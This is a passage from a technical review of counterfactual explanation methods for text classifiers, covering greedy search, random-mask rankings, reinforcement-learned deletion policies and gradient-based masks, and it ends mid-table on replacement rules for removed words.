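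These are all worst-case results, which rely on networks built to encode puzzles. They rule out a fast method that works for every neural network, but a method with no guarantee may still do well on classifiers trained on ordinary text, such as reviews and web pages.

### Best-first search

Martens and Provost had already designed a method of this kind, called SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification). It works as follows:

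1. Remove each word on its own and run the classifier. Record every word whose removal changes the label, and put the others in a pool of partial sets, along with their scores.
2. Take the partial set whose removal lowers the score most, and form every set that adds one more word to it.
3. Discard any of the new sets that contain a flip set already on record, because they cannot be minimal.
4. Remove each remaining set from the text and run the classifier. Record the sets that change the label and add the others to the pool.
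5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The pool keeps the older partial sets, so the search can return to them if a promising one leads nowhere.

In the three-word review with its original weights, removing "great" lowers the score most, so SEDC expands {great} first, which yields both minimal flip sets, {great, good} and {great, fun}. As printed, the algorithm never takes a set out of the pool after expanding it, so it would pick {great} again in every later round and find nothing new. Ramon and colleagues added a step to prevent this.

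SEDC runs the classifier far fewer times than a complete search does. If it never backtracks, finding a five-word flip set in a 120-word review takes 120 + 119 + 118 + 117 + 116 = 590 runs, and finding a 15-word set takes 1,695.

### When the first set is the smallest

For a linear classifier with two labels, Martens and Provost prove that the first set SEDC finds is a minimum flip set. The classifier's score is a constant plus one term for each word, which is the word's weight times a number based on how often the word occurs. Removing a word subtracts its term, no matter which other words have been removed. SEDC therefore removes the word with the largest term, then the next largest, and so on until the score crosses the threshold.

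Suppose this takes *k* words. The *k* − 1 largest terms did not add up to enough to change the label, and no other *k* − 1 words have a larger total, so no set of fewer than *k* words can change it. The proof still works if the classifier converts its score into a probability with a strictly increasing function.

With more than two labels there is no such guarantee, even if each label has a linear score. Removing a word changes several scores at once, and the word that raises the leading label's score most may also raise the second-highest label's score a lot.

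With a nonlinear classifier, the effect of removing a word depends on what else is missing. Suppose a classifier gives a review 3 points if it contains "wonderful" or "brilliant", with no extra points for having both. It adds 1 point each for "fun", "fresh" and "warm", then subtracts 3.5. A review with all five words scores 2.5. Some of the possible removals are:

| Removed | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
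| wonderful | 2.5 | positive |
| fun | 1.5 | positive |
| fun, fresh | 0.5 | positive |
| fun, fresh, warm | −0.5 | negative |
| wonderful, brilliant | −0.5 | negative |

Removing "wonderful" or "brilliant" alone has no effect, so SEDC starts with one of the one-point words. It finds {fun, fresh, warm} in its second round of expansion, though the smaller set {wonderful, brilliant} would also change the output. If it continues, it can also record {fun, fresh, wonderful, brilliant}, which isn't minimal because it contains that smaller set. The proof fails because removing two words together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

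Martens and Provost tried to fix this with a second search that starts from each set SEDC has found. It replaces two of the set's words with one other word from the text, then three with two, and so on up to five, trying at most 5,000 combinations. The search shortened fewer than 1 per cent of the sets, each by a single word, and took up to two hours per set. This suggests that SEDC's sets were close to the minimum, but the evidence is limited because the second search skipped cases over its limit, and a 500-word page has more than 255 billion ways to choose the five words for a swap.

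### The web-page study

Martens and Provost's main test used 25,706 web pages, half of them containing adult material, from a company that keeps advertisements away from unsuitable content. They trained two support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The linear SVM gives each word a weight and was 96.2 per cent accurate on the test pages. The SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel scores a page by its similarity to training pages, so a word's effect can depend on the other words on the page. It was 93.3 per cent accurate.

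They then ran SEDC, with its 30-word limit, on pages that the classifiers had marked as adult. The last two columns divide the linear SVM's pages into those it had marked wrongly and those it had marked correctly:

| | Linear SVM | RBF SVM | Linear, wrongly marked | Linear, correctly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages explained | 84% | 82% | 90.3% | 76.0% |
| Average words in smallest set | 15.1 | 11.1 | 9.2 | 15.3 |
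| Average number of sets found | 25 | 28 | 35.2 | 25.5 |
| Seconds to first set | 3 | 169 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The average sizes are a little too low, because they leave out every page that needed more than 30 words. The shares of pages explained are also hard to reconcile. The linear SVM marked far more pages correctly than wrongly, so its overall share should be close to 76 per cent, not 84. The figures may come from different samples of pages.

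The RBF SVM took almost three minutes per page because each run of the classifier was slower. Martens and Provost ruled out extra backtracking as the cause. Long sets took much more time to find, even with the linear SVM. Most of the printed examples with fewer than ten words took about a second, but a set of 35 words took 53 seconds. Martens and Provost also tried abandoning any set longer than the shortest found so far. This made no difference to the linear SVM's time and slightly increased the RBF SVM's.

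A developer would most want to examine the wrongly marked pages, and their smaller sets often pointed to a specific fault. On one page, removing "searches" and "airline" was enough to change the decision. Another page lost its adult label after seven words were removed, including "investments", "index" and "fund". The most similar page in the data shared 44 of its 57 words and was also labeled adult, which suggests that the classifier had learned from a doubtful label. In three other cases, the removed words showed that the page really was adult and the human label was wrong.

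A single list of the classifier's most important words explains few individual decisions, though it is easier to produce. Martens and Provost ranked the vocabulary by weight in the linear SVM and counted a page as explained if every word in one of its flip sets was near the top of the ranking. They needed more than 2,000 words, about 3 per cent of the vocabulary, to explain half the pages. Even "porn" was not among the top 700. The sets for 100 pages contained 810 different words, some in Spanish. A decision tree trained to imitate an SVM was no better as a summary, since it had 327 nodes and agreed with the SVM on only 87 per cent of pages.

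### Ranking words with random masks

SEDC starts by testing words one at a time, so it misses "wonderful" and "brilliant". Ramon and colleagues ranked words by their effect across many random masks, using two existing methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on copies of the text with random words missing. SHAP does much the same, but chooses and weights the copies so that the word scores approximate Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing a result among its contributors.

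Both methods score every word but don't determine how many words to report. Ramon and colleagues therefore removed words from the top of each ranking until the label changed. They called the resulting methods LIME-C and SHAP-C, where C stands for "counterfactual".

In the five-word example, this can work better than SEDC. Suppose each word is missing from half of the copies, independently of the others. Removing "wonderful" lowers the score by 3 points, but only when "brilliant" is also missing, which is half the time, so its average effect is 1.5 points. "Brilliant" has the same average effect, and "fun" has an effect of only 1 point. "Wonderful" and "brilliant" therefore rank first, and removing both changes the label. However, neither LIME-C nor SHAP-C guarantees a minimal set, because a highly ranked word may be unnecessary.

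Ramon and colleagues compared the three methods on 13 data sets. Three contained text: tweets about airlines, tweets sorted by topic, and newsgroup posts. The other ten recorded behaviour, such as Facebook likes. For each data set, they trained a linear and a nonlinear classifier. They allowed up to 30 features per flip set. LIME-C and SHAP-C used 5,000 altered copies, and SEDC stopped at its first flip set or after 50 rounds.

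| | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, linear: cases explained | 98.96% | 98.52% | 97.23% |
| All data, nonlinear: cases explained | 88.49% | 91.82% | 89.28% |
| Facebook, nonlinear: cases explained | 70.33% | 92.67% | 89.67% |
| Facebook, nonlinear: median seconds | 0.19 | 0.51 | 1.06 |
| Newsgroups, nonlinear: cases explained | 99.47% | 98.94% | 100% |
| Newsgroups, nonlinear: median seconds | 0.09 | 2.16 | 2.53 |

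SEDC did worst on nonlinear classifiers for which removing any one feature left the score unchanged. It then had to choose a feature at random, sometimes for several rounds, and could reach the 50-round limit without finding a flip set. Its running time also varied much more, from almost nothing to 212 seconds, whereas the other two methods never took longer than 9 seconds. On a fraud data set where positive cases were extremely rare, SHAP-C gave every feature a score of zero in the larger cases and so failed to explain up to a quarter of them. Raising the number of copies to 7,000 largely solved the problem.

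Ramon and colleagues recommend LIME-C overall because it was the most consistent, but SEDC did best on text alone. It was the fastest, and all three methods explained at least 98.9 per cent of the texts and had the same median set size, one or two words. But the texts were short. Without common words such as "the", the tweets averaged about 8 or 9 distinct words and the newsgroup posts between 60 and 70. SEDC would probably lose some of its advantage on long documents that need many words removed.

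Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, present FRED, a method that uses random masks to search for the set directly. FRED makes about 3,000 copies of a text, giving each word in each copy a 50 per cent chance of being replaced. The replacement is either a mask token or a random word with the same part of speech and, where possible, the opposite sentiment. For each candidate set, FRED takes the copies in which all the set's words have been replaced and compares the classifier's average confidence on them with its average on all copies. It reports the smallest set, of up to ten words, that lowers the average by at least 15 per cent.

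FRED runs the classifier only once per copy, however many sets it considers. But few copies lack every word of a large set. Of the 3,000 copies, about 94 lack all the words of a given five-word set. Only about three lack all the words of a given ten-word set, which is too few for a reliable average. The 15 per cent fall that FRED looks for may also not change the label, and FRED measures it from the average for texts with half their words replaced, not from the original text.

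On simple classifiers, FRED selects the words it should. Lopardo and colleagues prove that with a linear classifier it selects words in order of their weighted contribution, as SEDC does. If a classifier requires several particular words to be present, FRED selects the one that occurs least often, because removing every occurrence of that word changes the output with the fewest deletions.

The evidence for FRED on neural networks is weaker. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that its explanations are significantly more faithful than those of LIME, SHAP and Anchors, which looks for a few words that almost always preserve the label when kept. On long film reviews classified by RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT, the mask-token version of FRED scored 0.249 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.219 for LIME. But it removed 6.9 per cent of the words, while LIME removed only 3.8 per cent. The version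 of FRED that swaps in words of opposite sentiment also removed 3.8 per cent, and it scored 0.209. FRED therefore had no advantage over LIME on this test when both removed the same share of words.

### Comparing searches on an equal budget

A method can look better only because it runs the classifier more often. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, controlled for this by giving most methods a budget of about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. They used BERT classifiers on six text data sets, with 500 test texts from each and ten separately trained copies of the classifier.

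The baseline was random search, which tries random sets of a given size and keeps the best. Hase and colleagues also introduced parallel local search:

1. Choose a random set of the required size and measure how far its removal lowers the model's confidence.
2. Swap one word in the set for one outside it, avoiding any set already tried.
3. Keep the new set if it lowers the confidence further. Otherwise, return to the previous one.
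4. Continue for 100 passes. Do this from ten different starting sets and report the best result.

The starting sets matter because a single local search can end at a set that no swap improves, even though a better one exists. Running the ten searches side by side also saves time, since the computer can process their texts as a batch.

The scores below measure comprehensiveness in percentage points, averaged over removing 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words. Ordered search uses a quarter of its budget to rank the words with LIME and the rest to test sets of words in an order based on that ranking.

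| Data set | Parallel local search | Random search | LIME | Ordered search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 87.95 | 87.36 | 82.18 | 87.78 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 72.78 | 55.78 | 52.02 | 51.59 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 56.31 | 42.81 | 47.60 | 45.37 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 37.72 | 32.47 | 33.86 | 31.79 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 39.95 | 35.29 | 39.75 | 35.70 |

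Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. Its lead was small on SNLI, where the texts are short. A ten-word text has only 1,024 possible masks, so 1,000 random guesses can include many of them. On BoolQ, which has long passages, the lead was 17 points. On MultiRC, parallel local search effectively tied with LIME. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison on classifiers that were also trained on masked texts, and parallel local search again did best on most data sets.

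Ordered search did worse than LIME with the full budget on four of the five data sets, although Ramon and colleagues had suggested a similar combination of LIME and a further search. A more accurate ranking seems to have helped more than testing many sets based on a rough one.

Random search also beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons of sufficiency. Any new method should therefore have to beat random search with the same number of passes. Neither Martens and Provost nor Lopardo and colleagues tested this. Ramon and colleagues included a random baseline, but it stopped at the first flip set it found and did not use the remaining passes to look for smaller ones.

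Hase and colleagues fixed the number of words and searched for the largest change in confidence, whether or not the label changed. They did not test SEDC. One could adapt parallel local search to find flip sets by running it with one word, then two, then three, until the label changes. Each size would take up to 1,000 passes, though SEDC's first steps could check the smallest sets with fewer.

Running time is already noticeable with BERT. Parallel local search took about five hours for 500 of the longest texts at a single set size, or 36 seconds per text. Large language models need far more computation for each pass, so a search on them has to use fewer passes or start from better guesses. SPEX and ProxySPEX, which score combinations of words for such models, could supply those guesses, as LIME does for LIME-C. The search would still have to start over for each text, which Li and colleagues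 tried to avoid by training a policy to choose the words.

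## Finding the set by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result and making the actions that scored well more likely. Li and colleagues used it to train a second neural network to decide which words to remove from a text. This network is the policy, the model that assigns a probability to each possible action, which here means keeping or removing each word. The trial and error happens during training, on thousands of texts, so a new text doesn't need its own search.

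### The policy and its reward

Each training step has four parts:

1. The classifier reads a text and gives it a label. On the way, it computes a representation of each word.
2. The policy takes the representation of each word and outputs a probability of removing that word.
3. A random draw with this probability settles whether the word goes. Li and colleagues write 1 for a removed word and 0 for a kept one, the reverse of the masks used so far.
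4. The classifier labels the words that remain, and the policy receives a reward, a number that depends on the result.

The classifier stays fixed throughout. If it could change too, it might learn to switch labels after even a small deletion, and the removed words would no longer explain the original model.

The reward is zero if the label stays the same. If the label changes, the reward is 1 divided by the number of words removed, so removing one word gives 1 and removing ten gives 0.1. For a single text, a minimum flip set therefore receives the highest possible reward.

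Training, however, maximises the average reward, which is a different goal. Suppose one policy removes four words from every review and always changes the label, earning 0.25. Another removes two words from every review and changes the label in 40 per cent of them, earning an average of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Training favours the first policy, although two words would have been enough for many of the reviews. A policy that removed two words where that was enough and four elsewhere would earn 0.35, but it would have to learn to distinguish the two kinds of review from the representations. The original problem requires every solution to change the label, whereas the reward allows a trade between changing the label more often and removing fewer words.

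Li and colleagues also wanted the policy to remove phrases instead of scattered words. They subtract a penalty of γ, a constant chosen in advance, each time the policy switches between keeping and removing words as it moves through a sentence. Removing one run of words in the middle of a sentence requires two switches, one at each end, while removing two separate words there requires four.

They do not give the value of γ, and it matters a lot. With γ = 0.1, removals that change the label would earn the following:

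| Words removed | Reward before penalty | Switches | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| two adjacent words | 0.50 | 2 | 0.30 |
| two separate words | 0.50 | 4 | 0.10 |
| three adjacent words | 0.33 | 2 | 0.13 |
| four adjacent words | 0.25 | 2 | 0.05 |
| a whole sentence of 12 words | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

Removing three adjacent words now gives a higher reward than removing two separate ones, so the set with the highest reward may not be a minimum flip set, even for a single text. Deleting a whole sentence gives a higher reward than deleting four words from its middle, because it involves no switch within the sentence. When γ is above 0.125, removing two separate words that change the label gives a negative reward, which is worse than the zero reward for removing nothing.

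### Learning from random masks

Training improves the policy by following the gradient of the average reward, which is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises the average fastest. Training a neural network usually involves computing the gradient with calculus, working backwards from the output. That fails here because the random choice to keep or remove a word has no slope, and neither does a label that either changes or doesn't.

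Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of methods called REINFORCE that avoid the problem. Let π(z) be the probability that the policy produces the mask z, and R(z) the reward for that mask. The average reward J is the sum of π(z)R(z) over all masks. Its gradient, written with the symbol ∇, is

∇J = Σ ∇π(z) R(z) = Σ π(z) ∇log π(z) R(z)

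The second step holds because ∇log π(z) = ∇π(z) / π(z). The result is again an average over masks drawn from the policy, so one can estimate it without backpropagating through the classifier, by drawing a mask, measuring its reward and multiplying that reward by ∇log π(z).

Li and colleagues subtract a baseline *b* from the reward first, so the update follows

∇log π(z) × (R(z) − b)

The baseline is a prediction of the reward for this text under the current policy, made by another network trained for this purpose. Because the probabilities of all masks add up to 1, the baseline term averages to zero, so the estimate stays unbiased (correct on average). A good baseline also reduces the estimate's variance, which is how much it differs from one sample to the next.

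With the original weights, the label of the review with the words "great", "good" and "fun" changes only if the policy removes "great" and at least one other word. If the policy starts by removing each word with probability 0.5, all eight masks are equally likely. Without the switching penalty, the two masks that remove "great" and one other word get a reward of 0.5 each, the mask that removes all three words gets 0.33, and the other five get 0, so the average reward is 0.167. The gradient for the raw score behind each word's probability is 0.083 for "great" and 0.021 for each of the other two, so training at first raises the probability of removing "great" four times as fast.

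The baseline also affects which masks training favors. At the start, removing all three words gives a reward of 0.33, which is above the average of 0.167, so training makes that mask more likely. Once the average reaches 0.4, the same reward is below the baseline, and training makes the mask less likely.

Once the policy nearly always removes "great", it still has to choose between "good" and "fun". Li and colleagues describe the policy as deciding about each word from that word's representation, and they don't mention it using its earlier decisions. If the two representations are so alike that both words get the same removal probability, the best probability is three quarters. The average reward is then 0.375, compared with 0.5 for reliably removing one word and keeping the other. Martens and Provost found that ties between minimum flip sets are common, so this could happen often.

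### Why learning is slow

The policy receives a single reward for all its decisions in a text. If it removes ten words from a 120-word review and the label changes, training makes all ten removals more likely, including eight that may have had no effect. The credit given to useless removals averages out only over many samples.

The larger difficulty is reaching the first success. Suppose a review changes its label only when five particular words are all missing. A policy that removes each word with probability 0.05 will delete all five about once in 3.2 million tries. Until then, every mask earns zero apart from the switching penalty. That penalty is lowest when the policy removes nothing, so it discourages the deletions needed to change the label. Removing each word with probability 0.5 deletes all five once in 32 tries, but it also deletes about 62 words in total and earns a reward of about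 0.016.

From there, the pressure to shorten the set is very weak. Going from *k* words to *k* − 1 raises the reward by 1 / (*k*(*k* − 1)):

| Change in set size | Gain in reward |
|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 to 4 | 0.05 |
| 20 to 19 | 0.0026 |
| 60 to 59 | 0.0003 |

The penalty can outweigh these gains. Restoring one word in the middle of a removed run adds two switches. Even with γ as low as 0.01, this increases the penalty by 0.02, more than seven times the gain from shortening a set of 20 words to 19. A policy can therefore settle on sets that contain many unnecessary words, with no indication that this has happened.

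### The hotel reviews

Li and colleagues tested the method on about 870,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, averaging 120 words each. The reviewers had rated several aspects of each hotel from 1 to 5, and the experiment used the ratings for service, location, rooms and value. A guest who likes the rooms tends to like the service too, so a classifier could predict the rating for rooms from remarks about the staff. To limit this, for each aspect Li and colleagues kept the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the average of the others. The results therefore apply to mixed reviews, which make up a small part of the collection.

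They trained two types of classifier to predict the rating. One was a Bi-LSTM. The other was a memory network with attention, a mechanism that weights each word and each sentence by its relevance. For comparison they also trained SVMs on single words and on pairs of adjacent words. The table gives the percentage of ratings that each predicted correctly:

| | Bi-LSTM | Memory network | SVM, single words | SVM, word pairs |
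|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 37.5 | 43.2 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Location | 51.4 | 54.0 | 53.8 | 53.1 |
| Rooms | 29.8 | 39.4 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| Value | 30.5 | 38.0 | 39.0 | 46.1 |

Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The Bi-LSTM did worse than both SVMs on every aspect, and on rooms and value it was wrong about 70 per cent of the time. The memory network roughly matched the SVMs on service and location but did worse on rooms and value. When a classifier is usually wrong, the deleted words show what it responds to, but they may have little to do with why a guest gave a rating. One can still explain such a classifier, and its mistakes may be the most useful thing to explain.

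The evidence for the method itself is four reviews, printed once for each classifier, with the deleted words coloured by aspect. Li and colleagues conclude that the policy finds phrases about the right aspect. They also report that the Bi-LSTM needed more deletions than the memory network, and that its policy sometimes removed passages about other aspects or the hotel in general.

That is weak evidence for a search method. The paper does not report how often the policy changes the label or how many words it removes on average. It does not compare the policy with a greedy search such as Martens and Provost's SEDC, which could have been run on the same classifiers, or compare any set with the true minimum, which would have been possible for short reviews. It also does not test whether the deleted words help people to understand a decision.

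Li and colleagues also argue that the shorter and cleaner sets indicate that the memory network is the better classifier, since the policy works from the classifier's representations. But the memory network's policy may simply have had better inputs. A Bi-LSTM mixes information from the surrounding text into the representation of each word, which could make it hard for the policy to tell a word about the rooms from a nearby word about the staff. In the memory network, attention may already have singled out the relevant words. If so, the Bi-LSTM could have flip sets that are just as short, which its policy failed to find.

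Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. The simpler one is to run a search that uses only the classifiers' outputs, such as SEDC, on both classifiers and compare the sizes of the sets. The other is to train both policies on the same inputs, such as representations from a third model. If the Bi-LSTM still needed more deletions, the difference would come from the classifier. Even then, a larger set might only mean that the classifier was more confident, since it takes more deletions to overturn a wide lead for one label.

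The memory network is the more accurate of the two on all four aspects, and the accuracy figures are much better evidence of this than the coloured reviews.

### Better rewards in later systems

Most later systems that learn to delete input by reinforcement have the opposite aim: they try to keep the output the same. They perform prompt compression, which shortens the text given to a language model. The policy and the fixed model have the same roles as before, but the policy now earns a reward when its deletions leave the output unchanged.

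Jung and Kim (2023), in *Discrete Prompt Compression with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small policy to keep or drop each token of an instruction. They used ROUGE-L, which measures how far two texts share words in the same order, to compare the model's responses to the full and shortened prompts. If the score reached a threshold, the reward was the share of tokens removed. Otherwise, the policy received a fixed penalty. The policy removed 24.6 per cent of tokens on average. For the language model GPT2-XL, on task types seen in training, the responses' ROUGE-L score fell from 54.5 to 51.0.

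Learning to compress is easier than learning to find flip sets, where the policy starts from failure. In compression, keeping every word already counts as a success, and the policy can gradually delete more from there. Jung and Kim's reward also gives each deleted token the same value, regardless of how many are already deleted, so the incentive to reduce length doesn't weaken as it does with Li and colleagues' reward.

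They still had a problem with missing feedback. Their baseline is the reward for the mask that the policy currently rates most probable. If a sampled mask gets the same reward, the difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from that example. They therefore sample several masks per prompt and reward the policy for varying its choices.

Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2026), in *EffComp*, go further. Their policy selects sentences from retrieved documents so that a language model can answer a question from fewer of them. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct and on τ, the share of the text that remains:

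- If the answer is correct, the reward is α + (1 − α)(1 − τ).
- If the answer is wrong, the reward is −(1 − α)(1 − τ).

The constant α sets the weight of accuracy relative to length. With α = 0.8, a wrong answer based on a tenth of the text gets a reward of −0.18, and one based on nine tenths gets −0.02. Because the penalty shrinks as more text is kept, wrong answers push the policy towards keeping more text. A reward for flip sets could similarly favour larger deletions until the label changes and smaller ones afterwards.

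Their training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), also needs no separate network to predict the reward. It draws a group of masks for the same input, subtracts the group's average reward from each mask's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Applied to flip sets, this would restore the incentive to remove fewer words. Under Li and colleagues' reward, masks that change the label by removing 20 and 19 words get nearly equal rewards of 0.0500 and 0.0526. In a group of two, normalising turns these into −1 and +1. But if no mask in the group changes the label, all the rewards are zero and normalising them doesn't help.

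Because one reward still has to guide many decisions at once, Tungsununtham and colleagues store the best mask found so far for each example. After each round of reinforcement learning, they train the policy to reproduce these masks as if they were correct labels. Before reinforcement learning begins, they train the policy to pick out sentences that contain the answer. They also drop questions that the language model gets wrong when given all the sentences or right when given none, since the policy would learn little from deleting sentences in those cases. A flip-set policy could likewise be trained first on sets that SEDC has found, and skip texts that keep their label when every word is removed.

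On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the full system cut the text to about a fortieth of its length, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.6 to 36.3 per cent. On a similar set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, it cut the text to about a nineteenth, and accuracy fell from 29.1 to 25.0 per cent. In both tests, a separate ranking model first discarded 20 of the 30 retrieved documents, so the policy isn't responsible for all of the reduction.

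Later papers apply the same approach to other inputs. The policy in *Dynamic Token Compression for Efficient Video Understanding through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each piece of a video a probability of being kept, and a fixed language model supplies the reward. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026) is closer to Li and colleagues' aim. It trains a policy to alter an example step by step until the changed version gets another label, making it a counterfactual explanation, or until the policy runs out of steps. The reward includes a penalty that grows with the distance from the original.

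### One policy or a new search for each text

A trained policy needs two runs of the classifier, one to get the representations and one to check whether the label has changed. SEDC needs 590 runs to find a five-word flip set in a 120-word review.

The policy must first be trained, though, and ten passes over 50,000 reviews, with one random mask per review each time, would take 500,000 runs of the classifier on masked text. If the policy then saves 588 runs per review, it would have to explain about 850 reviews to make up for the training runs. That is worthwhile for a website that classifies thousands of reviews a day, but not for somebody who wants to understand three decisions. Li and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each classifier they wanted to explain, and a new version of a classifier would need a new policy.

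The policy can also fail on a particular text by choosing words whose removal doesn't change the label, whereas SEDC keeps searching until it finds a set that does or reaches a limit. One could combine the two by ranking the words by the policy's removal probabilities, deleting them in that order until the label changes, and then restoring any that didn't need to be removed. This would take a few dozen runs and confirm that removing the final set changes the label.

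Reinforcement learning can also run afresh for each text. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, do this to find which sentences of a document support a language model's answer. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options whose rewards are unknown at first. Here an option is a set of sentences to keep, and its reward is the average log-probability of the original answer when the model sees only those sentences. Their method, CAMAB, works as follows:

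1. Start with a rough estimate of each sentence's contribution and of how uncertain that estimate is.
2. Draw a random value for every sentence from the range the estimates allow, and keep the sentences whose value is positive.
3. Run the language model on those sentences and measure the reward.
4. Update the estimates and repeat until the budget of runs is used up.

The algorithm tries different combinations of the sentences whose contributions are uncertain and keeps the sentences that clearly help. Because the reward is continuous, it can learn from every run, even before the first success.

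With 40 runs per question on HotpotQA, removing CAMAB's top-ranked sentence lowered the log-probability of the answer by 0.521, compared with 0.475 for SHAP and 0.024 for a random sentence. In a separate test on 200 questions, people had marked CAMAB's top-ranked sentence as supporting evidence 78 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent for SHAP's. On news summaries the two methods were nearly equal. Pan and colleagues warn that their search can settle on a poor solution, and that SHAP may do better when the number of runs doesn't matter. CAMAB also assumes that sentences' contributions add up, which is wrong when two sentences contain the same fact, although its record of which sentences it tested together captures some of this overlap.

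### Masks with gradients

REINFORCE treats the classifier as a black box and learns from one reward per sample. When the classifier is a neural network whose internals are available, as in Li and colleagues' work, one can instead let the mask take values between 0 and 1, multiply each word's embedding by its value, and use gradients to find how the output responds to every word at once.

The choice between keeping and removing still has to be random during training, or the policy would never try alternatives. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) builds on a way of separating the randomness from the probability. For a word that the policy keeps with probability *p*, draw two random numbers, *g*₁ and *g*₀, from a fixed distribution called the Gumbel distribution. Keep the word if log *p* + *g*₁ is larger than log(1 − *p*) + *g*₀. This happens with probability exactly *p*. The relaxed version,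 also known as Gumbel-softmax, replaces the comparison with a smooth function:

m = σ((log(p / (1 − p)) + g₁ − g₀) / τ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is now a constant called the temperature. Suppose *p* is 0.7 and the random numbers differ by −0.5. With a temperature of 1, the mask value is 0.59, so the word is a little more than half present. With a temperature of 0.1, it is 0.97. As the temperature approaches zero, the value approaches 0 or 1, but the slope that training relies on vanishes for most draws.

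Allowing mask values between 0 and 1 lowers the variance of the gradient estimates. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020) switched to Gumbel-softmax for selecting evidence after finding REINFORCE "quite unstable". But these intermediate values also introduce bias, because the classifier receives partly masked words during training. A popular variant rounds the mask to 0 or 1 when running the model but computes gradients as if it hadn't. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), which concerns image generators, rates that variant high in both bias and variance, while REINFORCE has no bias and very high variance.

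The label change also needs a substitute, because it provides no gradient to train on. Finding flip sets this way would require training on a continuous quantity, such as the gap between the scores of the original label and the highest-scoring other label.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020). Their method, DiffMask, looks for the fewest words that preserve the output, so it finds sufficient subsets rather than flip sets. It draws masks from the Hard Concrete distribution, a relative of Gumbel-softmax that sometimes produces exact zeros, so some words are completely removed during training. It minimises the number of words kept, subject to a limit on how far the output may move, instead of dividing a reward by length. A multiplier on the limit rises during training as long as the output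 moves too far, which makes it harder to trade accuracy for a shorter set.

For the comparison, De Cao and colleagues used a small sentiment classifier and sentences of up to 25 words, short enough for an exhaustive search to find the true optimum. They fitted a separate mask to each sentence, so the test isolates the effect of the gradient method:

| | REINFORCE | DiffMask |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an optimal mask | 8.8% | 32.7% |
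| Agreement with the optimal masks (F1) | 73.6 | 80.8 |
| Words kept | 33.1% | 30.6% |

F1 combines the share of selected words that are correct with the share of correct words that are selected. DiffMask found the optimum almost four times as often as REINFORCE, but still missed it for two thirds of the sentences. REINFORCE also had a baseline here, a running average of past rewards. This is the best available evidence on how close a method like Li and colleagues' gets to the smallest set. It suggests that the policy would usually miss that set, probably by more on 120-word reviews.

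De Cao and colleagues also give a reason to prefer a trained predictor even when an exact search is feasible. In one of their tests, a network reads a list of digits and decides whether it contains more 8s than 1s. The exact search keeps only a single 8, because a list with one 8 and no 1s gets the same answer. But the network was right more than 99 per cent of the time, so it must have counted all the 8s and 1s. They use the term "hindsight bias" for the mistake of concluding that a model ignored a word because removing it doesn't change the output.

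DiffMask counters this by training a single predictor on all the examples to predict the mask from the network's intermediate values at one or more layers. In the digit test, the first layer's values don't show which digits matter, so the predictor keeps them all. From the next layer, it keeps every 8 and every 1 and drops the rest. When De Cao and colleagues fitted a mask to each example separately, the results again resembled those of the exact search. Li and colleagues also use a single policy for all texts, with the classifier's representations as input, so it may have some of the same protection, although they did not test for it.

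Relaxed masks have a weakness of their own, which shows up when one rounds them. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, trained a network to produce soft masks for a fixed classifier of DNA sequences, which it reads as strings of tokens much like text. Their training penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, as Li and colleagues' switching penalty does. The classifier assigns each sequence to one of four broad groups of organisms, and to narrower groups within them:

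| Accuracy | Four broad groups | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 97.4% | 71.7% |
| Soft mask | 98.4% | 95.5% | 69.9% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 52.6% | 40.9% |

The classifier lost almost no accuracy with soft masks, but the average mask value was 0.73 and few values were close to zero. Most of the supposedly hidden tokens were still partly visible, and the classifier was using them. Rounding the mask values to 0 or 1 removed these tokens completely, and accuracy on the broad groups fell by 22 points. A soft mask can therefore seem to identify a sufficient subset when the classifier still needs the words with low mask values.

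DiffMask's exact zeros reduce this leak. De Cao and colleagues also replace a removed word's embedding with a learned vector instead of a zero vector, because a zero vector may itself carry information for the classifier.

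## What replaces a removed word, and why the choice matters

A neural network computes its output from whatever numbers it receives, so a zero vector can raise or lower the score like any other input. Removing a word therefore has no definite meaning until one chooses a replacement rule, which specifies what the classifier receives in the word's place.

Martens and Provost did not face this problem, because their classifiers used only how often each word occurs. Removing a word sets its count to zero, which is ordinary because most pages lack most words. Networks that process words in order usually train on complete sentences, so a sentence with a gap is unlike their training data.

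### Five rules for one sentence

One film review in *Double Trouble* calls a film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". There are at least five ways to remove "stepping":

| Rule | What the classifier receives | Question it answers |
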